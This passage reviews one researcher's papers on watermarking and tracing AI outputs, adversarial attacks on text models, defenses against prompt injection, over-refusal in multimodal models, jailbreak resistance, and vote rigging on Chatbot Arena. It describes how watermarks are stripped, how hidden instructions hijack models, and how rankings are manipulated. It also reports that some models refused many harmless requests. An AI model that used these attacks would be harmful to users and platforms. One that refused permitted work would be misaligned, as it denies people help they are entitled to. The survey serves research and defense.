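The method assumes that customers can only submit queries, because anyone with access to the inner workings of a copy could look for the mask. The company must also record which customer has which mask. The result identifies a copy, not the person using it, so if someone stole a customer's login, the evidence would point to the customer.

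Hu and colleagues say existing tracing methods have "decent" accuracy against a single attacker but fail when attackers work together. If attacker A leaves a pixel unchanged and attacker B changes it by 0.04, averaging their two images gives a change of 0.02, which hides A's mask. Hu and colleagues therefore choose masks so that every group of attackers, up to a set size, has a different combination of shared masked pixels. The investigator then scores groups instead of individuals. This requires knowing how many attackers there were, and the number of groups to check grows quickly, reaching 161,700 with 100 customers and three attackers.

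### Watermarks for generated images

The same question arises with image generators, where the provider may want to know which user made a harmful picture, such as a deepfake. *A Watermark-Conditioned Diffusion Model for IP Protection* (Min, Li and colleagues, 2024) presented WaDiff, which marks each picture with a hidden code that identifies the user who generated it. WaDiff works with diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture appears.

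The authors first train two networks together, one to hide a 48-bit code in an image and the other, the decoder, to read it back. They then discard the first network and fine-tune the diffusion model so that the decoder can read the user's code in the pictures the model generates. The model receives the code as an extra input, and only its first block and the layer that feeds in the code need training. A second training goal keeps the output close to the original model's. The early generation steps, which settle the overall picture, use the same blank code for everyone. Only later steps use the user's own code, so different users get nearly identical pictures from the same starting noise.

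To trace a picture, the provider runs the decoder and looks for the user whose code matches the most bits. Among a million users, this identified the right one for 93.44% of pictures from Stable Diffusion and 98.78% from a model trained on ImageNet. StegaStamp, which adds a watermark after the picture is finished, scored above 99.9% on both. Min and colleagues argue that WaDiff is harder to avoid, because someone with a leaked model can skip a watermark that is added afterwards. But someone with a leaked WaDiff model could presumably frame another user by entering that user's code.

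Editing makes tracing less reliable. These are the results for Stable Diffusion with a million users:

| Change to the picture | Correct user identified |
|---|---|
| None | 93.44% |
| Resizing | 89.46% |
| Blurring | 87.40% |
| Color changes | 82.14% |
| JPEG compression | 80.30% |
| Resizing, compression and color changes together | 78.04% |
| Added noise | 72.50% |
| Noise added and removed by another diffusion model | 49.42% |

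The last row shows a deliberate attempt to remove the watermark. The attack defeated StegaStamp completely. WaDiff held up much better, but still identified the wrong user more than half the time. In these tests the system always picks the best match, so each error points to an innocent user. A provider could reduce such errors by not identifying anyone when the match is poor.

A related problem is that a picture that didn't come from the model can match a user's code by chance. Min and colleagues reported perfect precision when they required more than 80% of the bits to match, meaning that every picture they flagged was watermarked. Their precision figures at lower thresholds are close to what chance would produce if they compared each picture with just one code. With a million random codes, an unrelated picture would match seven or eight users above the 80% threshold by chance. A provider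 with that many users would need a stricter threshold or a longer code before accusing anyone.

### Watermarks for generated code

Watermarks for language models usually work through the choice of words. A model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each from a list of scored candidates. The watermark divides the candidates into a "green" and a "red" list and raises the scores of the green ones slightly. A detector that can reconstruct the lists then checks whether the text has more green tokens than chance would explain:

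z = (G − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

T is the number of tokens checked, G is how many are green, and γ is the share expected to be green by chance. If γ is one half and 70 of 100 tokens are green, z is 4, which is strong evidence of a watermark. If 14 of 20 tokens are green, the share is the same but z is only about 1.8, so the watermark is harder to detect in short texts.

Computer code is difficult to mark this way because the programming language dictates many of the tokens. Replacing the "def" at the start of a Python function with "func", for example, breaks the program. *Practical and Effective Code Watermarking for Large Language Models* (Guo and Cheng, 2025) introduced ACW, which uses the program's syntax tree, a map of its grammatical structure, during training to learn which parts can vary. It then applies the green and red lists to those parts based on context. Guo and Cheng report much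 better detection than earlier methods, with a negligible effect on whether the code works.

Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) describe a second system from the same group, CodeTracer, in *Optimizing Token Choice for Code Watermarking*. They trained a small network to decide where to place the watermark and which tokens to make green. They used reinforcement learning, rewarding the network when the code passed its tests and when the watermark was easy to detect. The detector needs only this small network, not the language model or the user's original request.

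On HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, the version of CodeTracer with the strongest watermark lowered the share of correct solutions from 65.42% to 60.82%. When set to wrongly flag 5% of unmarked programs, its detector found 46.34% of the marked ones, compared with 27.44% for the best older method tested. Renaming the variables lowered CodeTracer's detection rate to 29.11%, and automatic paraphrasing lowered it to 14.31%. The detector therefore misses most marked programs even before anyone edits them, so failing to detect a watermark is weak evidence that a person wrote the code.

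The more recent *MATRIX* (2026) reports an average detection accuracy of 99.20% for Python code, with at most 0.14% of programs no longer working correctly. It also did better than earlier methods after variables were renamed and after a language model restructured the code. Its accuracy isn't directly comparable with CodeTracer's result, which is a detection rate at 5% false alarms.

Choi, Gao and Duan (2026) argue in *Multi-Channel Spread-Spectrum Code Watermarking* that no watermark now in use can reliably show which model wrote a piece of code. Methods that work during generation, such as ACW and CodeTracer, require access to the model, so they can't mark code from a provider that doesn't take part, and someone can avoid the watermark by using a different model. Methods that mark finished code don't have this limitation, but according to Choi and colleagues, earlier ones could store at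 most four bits, enough to distinguish 16 sources. The method in their paper stores 24 bits, enough for about 16.8 million.

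## Language models: robustness, refusals and rankings

Cheng began working on language models as a doctoral student, with an attack on translation and summarization systems. Later papers study models that follow a stranger's instructions, refuse harmless requests or make reasoning mistakes, as well as rankings that a few people can manipulate.

### Seq2Sick

*Seq2Sick* (Cheng, Yi and colleagues, 2018) presents an attack on sequence-to-sequence models, which turn one text into another. Cheng is the first of five authors. The preprint came out four months before the hard-label attack on images.

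Text is harder to attack than images because the smallest possible change is a whole word. Swapping one word may change the meaning of a sentence, so the attacker has to swap as few as possible. The output also makes attacks harder, because a translation system can produce an almost endless number of sentences, and there may be some that no input will make it produce.

Cheng and his coauthors therefore designed two attacks that don't require a particular output sentence. In the non-overlapping attack, the new output must differ from the original at every word position. In the targeted keyword attack, the output must contain one or more words chosen by the attacker, in any position. In one of their examples, changing a single verb turns a German translation about a policeman helping protesters into one about a policeman arresting them.

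The attack is white-box. The model represents each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the attack adjusts these numbers to minimize

L(X + δ) + λ₁ · Σ ‖δᵢ‖ + λ₂ · Σ min over w of ‖xᵢ + δᵢ − w‖

X is the original sentence, made up of word embeddings xᵢ, and δᵢ is the change to word i. L again measures how far the attack is from success, and λ₁ and λ₂ weight the other two terms. The λ₁ term pushes most of the changes to exactly zero, so most words stay the same. The λ₂ term keeps each altered word close to a real word w, because most points in the embedding space don't correspond to any word. After every step, the attack also replaces each altered word with the nearest real one. The keyword attack failed on all 100 sentences tested when it made this replacement only once, at the end.

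They tested summarization on three sets of news text and translation from English to German on 500 sentences:

| Goal | Summarization: success | Words changed | Translation: success | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different word at every position | 84–86% | 2–3 | 89.4% | 3.5 |
| One keyword | over 99% | about 2 | 100% | 1.8 |
| Two keywords | 88–97% | 5–6 | 91.0% | 4.0 |
| Three keywords | 37–43% | about 9 | 69.6% | 5.3 |

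The sentences for translation had only 11.5 words on average, so getting three keywords into the output meant replacing nearly half of the input.

The changes were also easy to notice. For example, "A child is splashing in the water" became "A children is unionists in the water." To check that the meaning survived, the authors ran a sentiment classifier on 500 sentences, and only 2.2% changed sentiment. This is a weak test, since a sentence can change its subject completely without changing sentiment. The attack got "police arrest" into a summary about food shortages in North Korea by putting "detectives" and "apprehended" into the article, so the model was partly summarizing the article's new content.

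Cheng and colleagues concluded that sequence-to-sequence models are more robust than image classifiers. Most of their tests used LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one word at a time. On a transformer, the type behind today's language models, the success rate of the one-keyword attack was 17% lower. But the conclusion rests on the assumption that an attacker can change only a few words. Language models now read web pages, reviews and code written by strangers, who can add whatever text they like.

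### Instructions hidden in long inputs

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in material that a language model will read while doing another task. For example, a researcher could hide a sentence in a paper that tells an AI reviewer to praise it. *PISanitizer* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a defense for long inputs, in which a short instruction is hard to find. Cheng is the fourth of its six authors, all of whom are at Penn State.

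The defense gives the document to a separate, smaller model and tells it to follow the document's instructions. It then checks the model's attention weights, which show how strongly each word in the document influenced the first word of the answer. If a run of neighboring words has very high weights, the defense deletes it, then repeats the check up to five times. The main model receives only the cleaned document. Instructions that control models more effectively also tend to attract more attention, which makes them easier to detect.

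The tests used inputs of roughly 4,000 to 20,000 tokens. Against Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, six kinds of attack succeeded in 27% to 100% of cases without the defense and in at most 4% with it. One of the six uses gradients to choose extra tokens, much as Seq2Sick chose its replacement words. Without the defense, it succeeded at least 82% of the time on every task. The robustness that Cheng and colleagues saw in 2018 therefore offers little protection once an attacker can add text.

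Some newer models need the defense less. Without it, a simpler attack on GPT-5 succeeded at most 13% of the time on question answering and summarization. The method also assumes the document contains no legitimate instructions, so it could delete useful parts of a manual or a recipe.

### Over-refusal

Training a model to refuse harmful requests can make it also refuse harmless ones that look unsafe, a problem called over-refusal. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) built *MOSSBench*, which they describe as the first test of this problem for models that accept pictures as well as text. The paper appeared at ICLR 2025 as *Is Your Multimodal Language Model Oversensitive to Safe Queries?*. Cheng is the fifth of six authors, followed by Hsieh.

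The benchmark has 300 requests, each with a picture, in three groups of 100:

- **Exaggerated risk:** something in the picture looks dangerous but isn't, such as a model dinosaur in a zoo.
- **Negated harm:** the picture shows something harmful in order to oppose it, such as a poster against domestic violence.
- **Counterintuitive interpretation:** the request is harmful only on an unlikely reading. In one picture a girl holds a parrot, and the user asks whether it is safe to "put it in a cage".

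GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro generated the scenarios. The authors removed any that seemed harmful or unnatural, then asked five crowd workers to judge each remaining request. For 9% of the requests (about 27 of 300), most of the workers thought an AI couldn't answer without giving harmful content. The "harmless" label is therefore debatable for these requests, and a refusal rate of a few percent isn't necessarily a fault.

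The authors tested 20 models. These are the refusal rates of the main commercial ones, as judged by people:

| Model | How the authors used it | Version | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | Website | February 2024 | 76.33% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | API | February 2024 | 65.33% |
| Gemini Advanced | Website | Gemini 1.5 Pro, undated | 63.67% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | API | March 2024 | 55.33% |
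| Gemini 1.5 Pro | API | Undated | 34.67% |
| Claude 3 Opus | API | February 2024 | 30.67% |
| GPT-4o | API | May 2024 | 8% |
| GPT-4o | Website | May 2024 | 2% |
| GPT-4V | API | April 2024 | 2% |

The figure for Gemini Advanced may be an error, since its rates in the three groups average 62.67%. The nine open models had refusal rates between 0.67% and 16%.

Claude 3 Opus refused more than twice as often on the website as through the API, the interface for programmers. The authors suspected that the website had extra safety filters but could not confirm this. The highest refusal rates therefore reflect the whole product, not just the model.

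Li and colleagues also added clear malice to many of the scenarios to test whether models that refuse more harmful requests refuse more harmless ones too. In general, they did. When GPT-4V did the scoring, Claude 3 Sonnet refused 81% of the harmful requests and 55% of the harmless ones, while GPT-4V itself refused 42% and 3%. The open model IDEFICS was an exception, refusing 77% of the harmful requests but only 14% of the harmless ones.

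The authors gave Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro extra help with 30 refused requests to find out what caused the refusals. An accurate description of the picture often resolved the exaggerated-risk cases, because the models had misread it, for example by taking a toy gun for a real one. In the other two groups, most of the errors remained even after the authors explained both the picture and what the user wanted, so better vision alone wouldn't fix them.

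Newer models do well on XSTest, an older text-only test that mixes unsafe prompts with harmless ones that sound dangerous. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) lists scores between 0.95 and 0.99 out of 1 for six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page marks the test as saturated, meaning it no longer separates the best models. Results vary more on other prompts. On appliedscientific's *RefusalBench*, a leaderboard that includes models from 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 32% of harmless prompts and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 4%. None of these tests uses pictures, so they don't directly update Li and colleagues' results, which apply to models that are now more than two years old.

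### Reasoning from safety guidelines

The opposite failure is a jailbreak, in which a prompt gets a model to provide help that its safety training should prevent. Cheng has co-written research on jailbreak attacks, but ML Anthology lists none of it.

In *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) studied why ordinary refusal training fails. This training pairs many harmful requests with short refusals such as "I'm sorry". The model learns to refuse similar requests but often fails to do so when an attacker disguises them. This resembles the superficial safety that Cheng's group had found in backdoor removal, where models passed the usual test but failed a different one. The ICML 2025 version, titled *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines*, lists Cheng last of six authors, while the preprint lists Cheng fifth.

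The researchers first tested whether disguised requests are simply too hard for the model. They drew up to 128 answers to each attack and scored the best one. Attack success fell by 60% on average, and they concluded that the model has the knowledge it needs but doesn't use it consistently. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because a model that refuses only 2% of the time has a 92% chance of refusing at least once in 128 tries.

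Their remedy is to train the model to reason about each request before answering. They built the training data in four steps:

1. They took harmful requests from a public dataset and put a set of guidelines in front of each one. The guidelines call for step-by-step reasoning, reflection on that reasoning, a safety score from 0 to 1, and a final answer that takes the score into account.
2. GPT-4o wrote a response to each request, including the reasoning.
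3. One model checked that the reasoning followed the guidelines, and another, Llama Guard 3, checked that the answer was a refusal. The authors discarded responses that failed either check.
4. They removed the guidelines from the prompts, so that the model would learn to reason this way without seeing them.

The larger version of the dataset has 5,000 harmful requests and 30,000 ordinary ones. For comparison, the authors trained the same models on the same harmful requests paired with GPT-4o's plain refusals. The table shows how often each attack got a harmful answer from Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Only the undisguised requests resemble the training data.

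| Attack | 8B, plain refusals | 8B, guidelines | 70B, plain refusals | 70B, guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undisguised requests | 3.5% | 0% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Jailbreak Chat | 45.5% | 4% | 70% | 4% |
| Self Cipher | 58% | 0% | 94.5% | 0% |
| Past Tense | 50% | 17% | 40% | 19% |
| Persuasive Attack | 92% | 44% | 72% | 38% |
| PAIR | 96% | 68% | 94% | 58% |

The guidelines helped against every attack, but PAIR still succeeded more than half the time. When the authors added a new guideline to the prompt during use, PAIR's success rate fell to 14% on the smaller model and 4% on the larger. They had written that guideline after studying how PAIR got through, so the result is weak evidence about attacks nobody has seen yet. Llama Guard 3 both helped select the training data and scored the attacks, which may have favored the method slightly.

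Two existing methods that work on a model's internal representations did better. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, which already had safety training, Persuasive Attack succeeded 32% of the time before further training and 26% after training with guidelines. With the other two methods, it succeeded 4% and 2% of the time. Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to their narrow choice of guidelines and suggest combining the approaches.

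The training didn't make the models less capable overall. Average scores on coding, mathematics and tool use were two to three points higher than with plain refusals. But these tasks rarely look dangerous, so the scores don't show whether the models became more likely to refuse harmless requests, which is the problem Li and colleagues measured.

OpenAI researchers had described a similar idea, Deliberative Alignment, in December 2024. Later work has tried to remove the need for human-written guidelines. *Self-Guided Adaptive Safety Alignment* (2025) presents a method that derives a guideline for each task from contrasting cases.

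### Rigging a public ranking

Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks language models by user votes. A user enters a prompt, two anonymous models answer, and the user votes for the better answer. The site opened in May 2023, according to LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*. A high ranking is valuable publicity. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker could rig votes to move a model up or down the ranking. Cheng is the fifth of the paper's six authors and one of its two corresponding authors.

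The site ranks models by Bradley–Terry scores. If models a and b have scores r_a and r_b, then

P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_a − r_b))

Two models with equal scores are equally likely to win a vote between them, and the higher-scoring model is more likely to win as its lead grows. The site chooses the scores that best fit all the votes, so a vote between two models can change a third model's score.

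Suppose models T and A have played each other 100 times and won 50 each, so their scores are equal. R and B have also won 50 each against one another. The only other battles are 20 between A and B, of which B won 11, so the best fit puts B and R slightly above A and T. If someone then adds three votes for A against B, A leads B by 12 wins to 11, and the new fit puts A and T above B and R. T has overtaken R, although neither took part in the new battles.

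Most earlier work on rigging assumed that an attacker votes only when the target model appears in a battle, which happens about 1% of the time because the site has over 190 models. Min and colleagues proposed "omnipresent" rigging, in which the attacker votes in every battle for whichever result helps the target most. Both methods require the attacker to know which models are answering.

To avoid distorting the real ranking, the authors ran simulations on about 1.7 million past votes for 129 models. They report that hundreds of rigged votes can improve a model's rank, but the large gains required many more. With 20,000 rigged votes and an attacker who always knew the models' identities, the older strategy raised the target by about four places on average, and omnipresent rigging raised it by about ten. When the target never appeared in a new battle, omnipresent rigging still raised it by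 five or six places.

A more realistic simulation used 25 models and about 23,000 past votes. An attacker who could see only the public scores gained about three places on average, and one with the full voting record gained about five. Each rigged vote counts for more in such a small dataset, so these gains don't transfer directly to the full ranking.

The authors warned Chatbot Arena in September 2024. They also tested three defenses:

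- Suspending users who cast the same vote many times in a row removed about 80% of the gain from one simple strategy, but an attacker can vary the votes.
- A statistical test for unusual voting caught some attackers but missed most of those who mixed in ordinary votes.
- Discarding votes that contradict past results reduced the gain from omnipresent rigging from about ten places to six or seven. At that setting, the filter discards any win by a model with less than a 30% chance of winning, so it would also throw out many honest votes.

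The platform's response is best documented in a parallel study, *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, for which Huang et al. worked with the site's developers on defenses. The site already had bot protection, rate limits and a system for detecting malicious users, and the developers were adding reCAPTCHA tests and logins. Huang et al. estimated that changing the ranking takes roughly a thousand votes, counting only battles in which the attacker thinks the target is present. Min and colleagues counted every battle and estimated that the same strategy takes more than 10,000 battles to move the target a single place.

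*Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) reports that rankings based on Chatbot Arena data are still open to strategic voting, and to manipulation through the choice of prompts and of which models to enter. Like the 2025 study, it relies on simulations, and its main results assume that the attacker can identify the models. The cost of rigging the rankings despite the site's current defenses is therefore still uncertain.

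### Finding errors inside an answer

Language models often produce hallucinations, which are false or illogical statements that read as fluently as true ones. To locate these errors within an answer, Min, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, trained detectors that score each token by how likely it is to be part of an error. Cheng is the fourth of five authors.

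Four language models marked the errors in the training answers, and the more reliable models' marks were given more weight. The detectors were then tested on mathematics, using the judgments of GPT-5 and o3 as the correct labels. The smallest detector, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored 61 to 65 out of 100 at locating errors, while QwQ-32B, a reasoning model about 50 times larger, scored 51 to 56. However, the small detector wrongly flagged 5% to 11% of the text in correct answers, compared with less than 1% for QwQ-32B.

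The detectors did less well on unfamiliar material. A larger detector, with 8 billion parameters, scored about 65 on one set of mathematics problems but only 41 and 49 on two sets of coding problems. Adding code to the training data raised the coding scores to 70 and 74. Extra training data helped less when a different model wrote the answers. The detector scored 41 on mathematics answers from Gemini 2.0 Flash, and training on more of that model's answers added only one point.
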